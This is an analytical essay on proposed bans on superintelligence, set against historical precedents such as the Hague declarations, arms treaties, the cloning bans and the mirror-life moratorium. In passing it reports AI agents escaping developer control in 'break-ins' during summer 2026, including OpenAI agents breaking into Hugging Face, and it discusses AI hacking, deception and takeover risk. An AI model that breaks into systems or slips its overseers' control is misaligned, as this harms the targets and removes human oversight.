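Physicists had done a similar calculation before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because they worried that the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They judged the margin of safety satisfactory, and Idle Words attributes their confidence to how well they understood the laws of nuclear reactions. But understanding those laws doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing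 boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that nobody knew whether such organisms might endanger public health. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous microbes.

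Some scientists thought the worry was excessive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at a 1973 meeting that precautions would use up grant money and slow cancer research, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk."

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA. The second was joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with rules on containment. Researchers would have to plan containment for every experiment and match it to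 the estimated risk. For riskier work, they would use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. Scientists then tested the danger. In one set of experiments, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

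The feared epidemics never happened, even though the technology was developed. Precaution probably wasn't the main reason, because researchers have done vast numbers of experiments under the looser rules without causing an epidemic. Precaution may have mattered more for the most dangerous experiments, which still require strong containment. The pause also gave scientists time to identify those experiments, and it delayed little research because it lasted about seven months and covered only some of the work.

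Supporters of a conditional ban could therefore cite Asilomar themselves. But Asilomar worked well partly because biologists could test the danger on mice. A pause on superintelligence would be much less useful if nobody could find an equally safe test.

### Confident denials

People who dismissed new technologies have also been badly wrong. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Physicists discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei could split, and built the first reactor in 1942. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's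 remark.

Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms, the method he knew, used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method. The New York Times made a similar mistake in October 1903, when it guessed that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, rather than about 4.5 billion, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helped to heat it.

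These examples count against anyone who is confident that superintelligence is decades away because it needs a conceptual breakthrough, as LeCun believes. Szilard had his idea within weeks of an expert's assurance that there was nothing to find. But confident denials are often correct. Most physicists soon dismissed the 1989 claim that cold fusion could produce nuclear power in a jar on a laboratory bench, and nobody has made it work since. The failed denials show that experts can be badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

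### How people choose the examples

Lists of false alarms can make warnings seem wrong more often than they are. People remember grey goo because it was dramatic and came to nothing. An alarm that proves correct, such as Alice Hamilton's warning about leaded petrol, soon looks like ordinary knowledge, and people stop thinking of it as an alarm.

In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency and judged that only four were false alarms. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. Hansen and Tickner were sympathetic to precaution, so a critic might have counted more than four, but probably not most of the 88.

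Some alarms are also still unresolved. Nobody has built mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, but it is too early to call the fear of it a false alarm. Joy's essay belongs only partly on a list of failed alarms. He was too optimistic about assemblers, but he also warned about intelligent robots, which he thought might be possible by 2030.

Even a fair list would have to be long to be reassuring. Suppose that *n* feared technologies each had the same independent chance of causing a disaster, and none did. The 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure is too rough for short lists, and the exact upper limit, again at 95% confidence, is

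$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three technologies this is 63%, and for thirty it is still almost 10%. Few people would accept a 10% chance of extinction. The calculation also assumes that the technologies are alike, which favours the sceptics, because we can learn very little from a collider about a machine that can plan.

### Extinctions that nobody could record

No list of past alarms can include one that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the cosmic-ray argument. If planets often exploded, any observers would still be on a planet that had survived, and they would see the same unbroken record of survival that we do.

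Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to humanity's own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year, although Ord and colleagues note that this result depends on a complex model of how planets form.

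Smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them, so Ord and colleagues suggest checking estimates of catastrophic risk against the smaller accidents that the same theory predicts. For AI, this makes the break-ins of summer 2026 better evidence than humanity's survival so far. The break-ins show that developers can temporarily lose control of an agent, but not what would happen if the agent were much more capable.

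### Money and motive

ETC Group argued in 2003 that it was "bad science" to dismiss any research with so much money and so many industries behind it, and put public and private funding for basic nanoscale research at about $4 billion in 2002. But that money went to things like coatings, electronics and drug delivery. Almost none of it went to self-replicating machines, and improving a nanoparticle for sunscreen doesn't bring grey goo any closer.

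AI differs in both how much money is being spent and what it is for. Four companies spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres, which is about a hundred times as much before adjusting for inflation. Several leading AI companies openly say that they are trying to build superintelligence. Even those that only want to sell software have a reason to move towards it, because an agent that can do longer and more varied tasks without help is a better product. Drexler concluded that nobody would profit from making a free-roaming replicator, but a system that could do any job would probably be profitable.

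A sceptic could still hope that AI will change as Drexler's designs did, with specialised tools proving cheaper and more useful than a general system. AI companies have mostly found the opposite so far. Heavy spending can also fail. In the decade after 1983, the United States spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that was never built.

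Funding makes superintelligence more likely to arrive than grey goo was, but not more likely to be dangerous. The Large Hadron Collider also cost billions and did no harm. Physicists had good reason to expect that, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable record for a machine that greatly outperforms every human.

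## Laws that banned technologies before they could be built

Campaigners usually cite precedents in which governments restricted technologies that were already in use. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point to restrictions on nuclear power, new drugs and hairdressing. Their MIRI colleague Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds nuclear arms control and the Montreal Protocol. Bans that came before the technology are a better test of whether it is absurd to ban something nobody can build, though in several of the best-known cases somebody already had a prototype.

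### Balloons and gas shells

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted two declarations on weapons that barely existed. One was a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, armies had already used balloons on a small scale. In 1849 Austrian forces besieging Venice released unmanned balloons carrying bombs, most of which missed. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, but the ban covered aeroplanes too, because it extended to "other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*).

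The delegates had first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it. He argued that balloons were useless because nobody could aim from them, but that a better flying machine might one day save lives by deciding battles quickly. This is the objection that a technology is too poorly understood to ban, and the delegates responded by giving the ban an expiry date.

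The ban held for its five years, and governments gave up almost nothing by observing it, since no army had an aircraft worth using. It expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers first flew. When governments met again in 1907, progress in flight had made the great powers more cautious about a ban, and of these powers only Britain and the United States ratified a renewal. Italy did not, and in November 1911 one of its pilots dropped bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya.

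The other declaration banned projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, in the ICRC text. Inventors had proposed gas shells since at least the 1850s, but no army used them. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the ban, partly because nobody had properly tested such a shell and the delegates would be voting without knowing its effects. The United States never joined. Britain acceded in August 1907, according to the Foreign Office's treaty records, FCDO (1907).

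This ban failed as soon as gas became useful. In April 1915, with the western front deadlocked, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres and let the wind carry it to the enemy. Because a cylinder is not a projectile, Germany could claim that it had kept to the declaration's wording. By 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells and could not make that claim. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the war, and *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* concludes that the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare at the time. Mahan was right that the delegates knew very little about gas shells. But knowing more probably would not have saved the declaration, because it had no inspectors or penalties, and armies at war wanted the weapon.

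### Orbit, the seabed, the weather and lasers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Both superpowers had large rockets and nuclear warheads, so they could probably have put nuclear weapons there. The Soviet Union was already testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing it. It deployed this missile from 1969 to 1983, and the United States accepted that a partial orbit did not break the treaty. As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon into a full orbit. Countries gave up little by forgoing these weapons, because missiles on land were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control.

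In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Such a weapon would work better against satellites than missiles on land do, so the Outer Space Treaty may be harder to uphold now than it was in 1967.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans the same kinds of weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Engineers could probably have built them, but submarines could already carry missiles and had the advantage of mobility. The treaty seems to have held, but it is the weakest evidence of all that early bans work, because hardly anyone wanted what it prohibited.

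The environmental warfare convention of 1977 covers some techniques that are still science fiction, such as artificial earthquakes, but it also covers weather modification, which the United States had already tried in war. Between 1967 and 1972, US aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The convention prohibits hostile uses only if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, so lawyers could argue that causing a modest rainstorm over an enemy road is still legal. It does not restrict peaceful cloud seeding. No government is known to have broken the convention, but the Vietnam flights had produced doubtful results, so governments were mostly giving up an unreliable weapon.

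Blinding lasers were even further developed when they were banned. China displayed one at arms fairs in 1995, and the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. Governments adopted a ban that October, and the United States cancelled its weapon the same month. The ban covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness as their only combat function "or as one of their combat functions", which closes the loophole that "sole object" had left open in 1899. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and dazzlers, but none has made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

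### Cloned babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It had taken 277 attempts to get one lamb, and nobody knew whether the method would work in people. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed a protocol against cloning human beings. Britain passed a ban in 2001. The United States has never had a federal law against human cloning, though several states have banned it.

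Almost every government opposed cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it. But the United States and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries wanted to allow. The negotiators never resolved this, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The push for a wider ban had prevented a treaty against cloning babies that nearly every government would have accepted.

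No one has shown that they have cloned a person. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced evidence. The technical barrier is lower now, because Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018 after implanting 79 embryos. The prohibition has still held, even where it is only a norm. The risk to the child has helped a lot, and so has the lack of demand, since most people who want children have easier ways to have them.

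A similar norm survived a serious breach in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison for three years.

### Mirror life

The closest current parallel to a ban on superintelligence is the effort to prevent mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. Life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some of these molecules. A cell made entirely of mirror molecules should work normally, because its parts would still fit together, but nobody can make one yet.

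In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone, and it could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports the researchers' view that the capability was "at least a decade away". *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 10 to 30 years.

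Some of the people who gave the warning had worked towards mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes a $4 million grant that the US National Science Foundation made in 2019 to design and build them. Such projects have since shrunk or ended. The signatories who wrote for Think Global Health know of no scientist who still has mirror life as a long-term goal.

The objections to banning mirror life are very similar to those against banning superintelligence. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that the warning about mirror bacteria was "like banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". He also expected them to compete poorly with natural bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that other researchers doubt the wisdom of moratoriums before anyone has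 established that mirror life is feasible. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, recorded in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Romy Chakraborty called it "currently premature" to identify ways of reducing the risk.

Ellington's comparison would be a good argument against banning all mirror molecules, which have many possible uses. It is a weaker argument against banning mirror organisms, because society can recover from cybercrime and the transistor's benefits were enormous. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where some of the signatories work, can think of no beneficial use for mirror bacteria (*Risks of mirror bacteria*). That is slightly overstated, since drug manufacturers might want bacteria that viruses can't infect, but chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria.

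Other critics question the biology. A Dr. Perrin, quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), thought the warning said too little about how well the immune system and existing drugs might work against mirror life. Ireland reports that later computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, while the evidence on immunity is less certain. Researchers can safely test part of this by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that reproduces.

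In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. They say that there are few reliable early warnings, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want governments to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long.

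Governments and funders have moved fairly quickly, though mostly without passing laws. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, it calls for a conditional ban. A UNESCO committee then recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for the work.

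The strongest measure so far is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes biological agents more harmful, and a footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the definition. According to another footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation, so a private company could still try to build a mirror cell with its own money.

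The campaign has left most mirror research unrestricted. John Glass, one of the signatories, sees "absolutely no reason to prohibit" mirror peptides, short protein-like molecules that could make longer-lasting medicines. An expert note published by the UK government (2025) warns that banning all mirror research could end useful work on drugs and materials, so it distinguishes mirror components from anything that can replicate itself.

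Biosecurity experts disagree about whether to allow mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Even Ellington, who had thought the alarm premature, suggested at the 2025 workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line.

### Why some bans held

| Ban | What was already possible | What it prohibited | What it cost | Whether it held |
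|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | crude balloon bombs | dropping explosives from the air, for five years | almost nothing before useful aircraft | until it expired; most great powers refused to renew it |
| Gas shells, 1899 | industrial gases, but no shells in service | shells with the sole object of spreading gas | little until 1915 | no |
| Orbit, 1967 | nearly everything needed; a partial-orbit missile in testing | weapons of mass destruction in orbit | little, given missiles on land | yes, as far as anyone knows |
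| Seabed, 1971 | probably feasible, never deployed | the same weapons on the ocean floor | little, given submarines | yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | cloud seeding, already used in war | hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | an unreliable weapon | no known breach |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | working weapons | lasers designed to blind permanently | a few small programmes | largely |
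| Cloned babies, from 1997 | cloned sheep | reproductive cloning, in many countries | little, except where bans also covered embryo research | yes |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | some mirror molecules | US federal funding, plus voluntary pledges | a few research projects and possible industrial uses | too early to say |

Military or commercial value explains most of these results. The space and seabed treaties banned things governments had little reason to want, so they may not have prevented much. The laser ban is better evidence that a prohibition can change behaviour, because two countries had working weapons and at least one gave up its programme. But no army depended on those weapons, and gas shells had seemed equally dispensable in 1899 until a long war made them valuable.

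A ban also works better when it draws a clear line, particularly one that leaves useful work alone. Everyone knows what a cloned baby is, and a ban on cloning babies doesn't stop anyone from studying cells. The 1899 Hague declaration was also clear when it banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread poisonous gas, but it let armies spread gas by other means.

How much the people trying to build a technology stand to lose seems to matter more than whether anyone has already started. People were building blinding lasers when governments banned them, and no army was seriously developing gas shells in 1899. Mirror-life researchers gave up a few grants, and most could move to related work.

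A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up far more economic value than any of the bans above. Scher compares the market for ozone-destroying gases at the time of the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. Those figures measure different things, but Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, so a government that banned superintelligence would have to restrain some of its richest firms, whereas the superpowers could keep nuclear weapons out of orbit by restraining themselves.

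It is also unclear where a ban should draw the line. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and wants to stop early because nobody knows where the edge is. Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement tries to identify a recognisable step that comes before the danger, like the mirror ribosome. But biologists can do most of their work without a mirror ribosome, while AI companies already rely on AI for much of their research.

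If the campaigners are right, superintelligence, like mirror life, would probably kill its makers along with everyone else. That would make it useless as a weapon, whereas an army that used gas could hope to win. Companies and governments would therefore have a selfish reason to comply with a ban, but only if they believed the warning. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may pursue mirror life because they reject the warning about it, and many people in AI reject the equivalent warning about superintelligence. A ban could not rely on fear alone to restrain them, so it would need the inspections and penalties that the gas declaration lacked.

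## Whether banning something nobody can build is free

Inspections and penalties would cost just as much if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. This is a problem for a quick reply that supporters of a ban can give to sceptics, which is that there is no reason to oppose one. According to this reply, a ban might save everyone's life if somebody can build superintelligence. If nobody can, the ban costs nothing because it will never stop anyone from doing anything.

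The argument that the world loses nothing by banning a technology nobody can build resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should bet on God's existence because they would gain everything if they were right and lose nothing if they were wrong. The AI version works well against someone who calls a ban a law against science fiction, but MIRI's researchers, who strongly support a ban, don't rely on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, burden industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in the technology.

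The argument fits in a small table:

| | Superintelligence is impossible | Superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it | nothing lost | catastrophe avoided |
| Don't ban it | nothing lost | possible catastrophe |

The main attraction of this table is that nobody has to estimate a probability to use it. Banning does as well as not banning in the first column and better in the second, so it is the better choice however unlikely the second situation is.

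The second column assumes that superintelligence would be dangerous. If it were possible and safe, a ban would deprive people of enormous benefits, so the table needs a third column in which the ban is the worse choice. A conditional ban would reduce that loss, but people would still have to wait for scientists to agree that superintelligence was safe.

The top-left entry is the bigger problem. The ban does no harm there only if it affects superintelligence and nothing else. If it also stops people from building ordinary useful AI, the entry becomes a loss. Even a small loss breaks the argument, because the ban is then no longer the better choice in every column. Legislators would have to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain catastrophe, and for that they would need the probabilities that the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

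A law that forbids only an impossible kind of AI can't ruin the AI industry. When the Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, engineers lost nothing, because the rule affected only machines that could never work. Sceptics who say both that superintelligence is impossible and that banning it would be ruinous must think that the ban would also forbid something else.

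Daniel Castro of ITIF avoids this contradiction. In ITIF's statement on the Sanders-Casar bill, he calls the worst risks speculative rather than impossible, and he objects to "a sweeping ban on future advances" in AI. Whether that description is fair depends on how much the bill would ban.

### How far the proposals reach

Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of the six precursor traits, and the rule covers systems that a company uses only internally. According to Roll Call and Reason, the list includes the capacity to:

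- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason that leading AI companies already have systems with some of these traits. Schlangen cites the sponsors' press release for the bill, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that exist now. Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, although Casar referred to the bill when an interviewer asked how a ban on such improvement would work.

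A court would interpret the law rather than the press release, and it might decide that "automate" means automating the whole research process. No system can do that yet. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. But the same clause covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which comes close to that standard. The hacking trait is clearer. At least one company has built a system with it, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Deception is even easier to show if courts take the word literally, since Pluribus, a 2019 poker program, bluffed well enough to beat professionals.

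Companies sometimes get around a ban based on a list of traits by removing a trait and selling nearly the same product. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 covered rifles with certain combinations of features, such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks, and manufacturers soon sold very similar rifles without them. AI companies would find this much harder, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is also good at exploiting them. Sanders and Casar wanted their new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they seem to expect that developers can remove one capability and leave the rest. If that isn't possible, the list would effectively ban good programming assistants.

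Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. He is right about the pause, which affects only systems above 10^25 operations. But the bill's ban on certain traits appears to apply to systems of any size that show one of them.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also goes beyond superintelligence. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. It would ban systems able to damage national security by subverting or displacing human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict precursors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

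MIRI's proposal goes furthest. It appears in two forms, the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues and If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The paper sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule | Rough cost of reaching the limit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | prohibited | $2 million |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | needs approval and monitoring | $20,000 |
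| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site | prohibited | $500,000 |
| Research that advances frontier AI or would undermine monitoring | restricted | not applicable |

The two training costs assume, as before, that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $20 million. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. The limit of 16 chips is meant to make a large secret training run hopelessly slow. Reaching 10^24 operations on 16 of them would take

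$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

That is two years at full speed, or about four at a more realistic half speed. But the same chips could pass 10^22 operations in a week or two, so the chip limit does little to enforce the approval rule.

MIRI's proposed training limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, used about four and five times as much compute as MIRI would allow. Under the limit, nobody could train another model on that scale, though neither is close to the best models of 2026. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable.

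The draft treaty also bans activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. A developer that exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build it. A company that trained a translation model above the limits without permission would therefore be in the same legal position as one that was openly trying to build superintelligence.

This reach is deliberate, because the campaigners believe a ban on the finished product would come too late. But it means the top-left entry of the table can't be zero for any of these proposals.

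### Delayed benefits

Castro lists medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower prices among the benefits a ban would delay. He gives no figures, and it would be hard to produce good ones for inventions that don't exist. But if superintelligence is impossible, every system above MIRI's limit is ordinary software, and each useful product the ban prevented would be a loss with no reduction in the risk from superintelligence to offset it.

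The loss in medicine may be smaller than Castro suggests, because some of the most useful scientific AI is fairly small. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with roughly 3 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a third of the level at which MIRI would start to require approval, and the program earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers could probably keep building tools like it, unless the research limits prevented it. But under the ban, nobody could have legally trained the general-purpose models that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. If future cures depend on such models, the ban would delay those cures. If one of them would save 20,000 lives a year, 100,000 people would die because of a five-year delay, and nobody could identify them or know that the ban had caused their deaths.

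Castro also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI and take the lead. Scher and colleagues largely agree that this would happen under a national pause. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think even a joint halt by the United States and China would last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere overtook both, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. A global ban would address Castro's worry about China, but it would need far more enforcement.

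### Inspection and enforcement

The inspections themselves need not be very expensive. The AI Futures Project estimated that monitoring equipment would add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. The four biggest spenders invested roughly $400 billion in 2025. Even if all of it had gone into data centres, the equipment would have added at most $4 billion. The International Atomic Energy Agency has safeguards agreements with more than 180 countries, and its regular budget for inspecting their nuclear material is well under €200 million a year.

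The intrusion would be harder to accept. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by studying power use and supply chains, and officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could leak sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian governments, but they think the current race is a greater danger to freedom.

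Enforcement could also lead to war. The draft treaty provides for "Protective Actions" against illegal development, and a note in *If Anyone Builds It* compares the danger from one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If sceptics are right that superintelligence is impossible, governments might attack a country to stop a project that could not have succeeded.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a partial precedent. The United States and Britain invaded largely on the claim that Iraq had forbidden chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. Iraq had found it very hard to prove that it did not have the weapons. Data centres are easier to find than hidden chemicals, so inspectors could probably settle most disputes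 about training runs, but it would be much harder to settle a dispute about whether a laboratory had discovered a dangerous algorithm.

### Rules tied to today's methods

Early rules have to describe the technology that exists when people write them. In the notes to its draft treaty, MIRI concedes that the treaty's definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. But if a narrower treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence. If that route needed few specialised chips, the treaty would be much harder to enforce.

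Governments have tried limiting computing power before. In 1999, American export rules treated any computer above a certain speed as a potential military risk. Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the limit, so the company could not freely sell it in about 50 countries. The government raised the limit within months and had to keep raising it as ordinary computers improved.

MIRI's draft would allow quicker changes by letting the head of a new international agency change the compute thresholds and research limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved them. If superintelligence is impossible, the main change needed is to relax unnecessary restrictions. But this power would probably work better for tightening the rules, because it is hard to argue that a delay in relaxing them is a security risk.

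### A speed limit that lasted 52 years

In April 1973 the United States adopted a real speed limit much like the imaginary one for airliners in 1925. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States. No airline offered supersonic flights yet, although Concorde had been in testing since 1969 and entered service in 1976.

The FAA had a good reason, because an aircraft flying faster than sound makes a boom that is loud on the ground. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance of the booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, causing up to eight a day for about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with the noise.

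But the rule limited speed rather than noise. In 1973 this made little difference, because nobody knew how to build a quiet supersonic airliner. Later it gave manufacturers little reason to develop one, because a quiet airliner would have been illegal too. In 2003 NASA and its partners showed that reshaping an aircraft's nose could soften the boom. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to review the rule every two years, but the early reviews left it in place. In January 2025 a small test aircraft built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California without an audible boom on the ground. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit and write a noise standard instead.

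It is hard to know what the rule prevented. Concorde could fly at full speed over the ocean but still attracted only two airlines, both government-supported, mainly because it used so much fuel. Quiet supersonic airliners might also have failed commercially, but manufacturers had little chance to find out. This illustrates Collingridge's concern about mistakes that are slow and expensive to discover.

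The rule doesn't seem to have depended on the entrenched interests that Dean Ball worries about. For most of the time it was in force, few people lost enough from it to fight it, because the airliners that might have benefited from repeal did not exist.

Like the FAA's speed limit, a limit on training compute restricts something that may accompany the danger rather than the danger itself. If researchers found a way to train large models safely, the limit would still forbid it until officials changed the number. The limit might last especially long if superintelligence were impossible, because nobody may ever be able to prove that, so officials would always have a reason to keep it another year.

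### Attention to present harms

Some critics think talk of superintelligence distracts politicians from what AI is doing now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation gets in the way of regulating existing harms, such as the power of large technology companies, dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

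Their review usefully criticizes the papers, but reading papers can't show whether concern about extinction makes people neglect other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this more directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

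Legislators, unlike survey participants, have to divide their time among bills. Pinsent Masons notes that limited parliamentary time is one reason why British private members' bills, including Sobel's, rarely become law. A new Department of AI would also need technical experts whom other regulators want to hire. A ban would therefore probably divert some time and staff from other work, though a short bill would divert much less than a new department.

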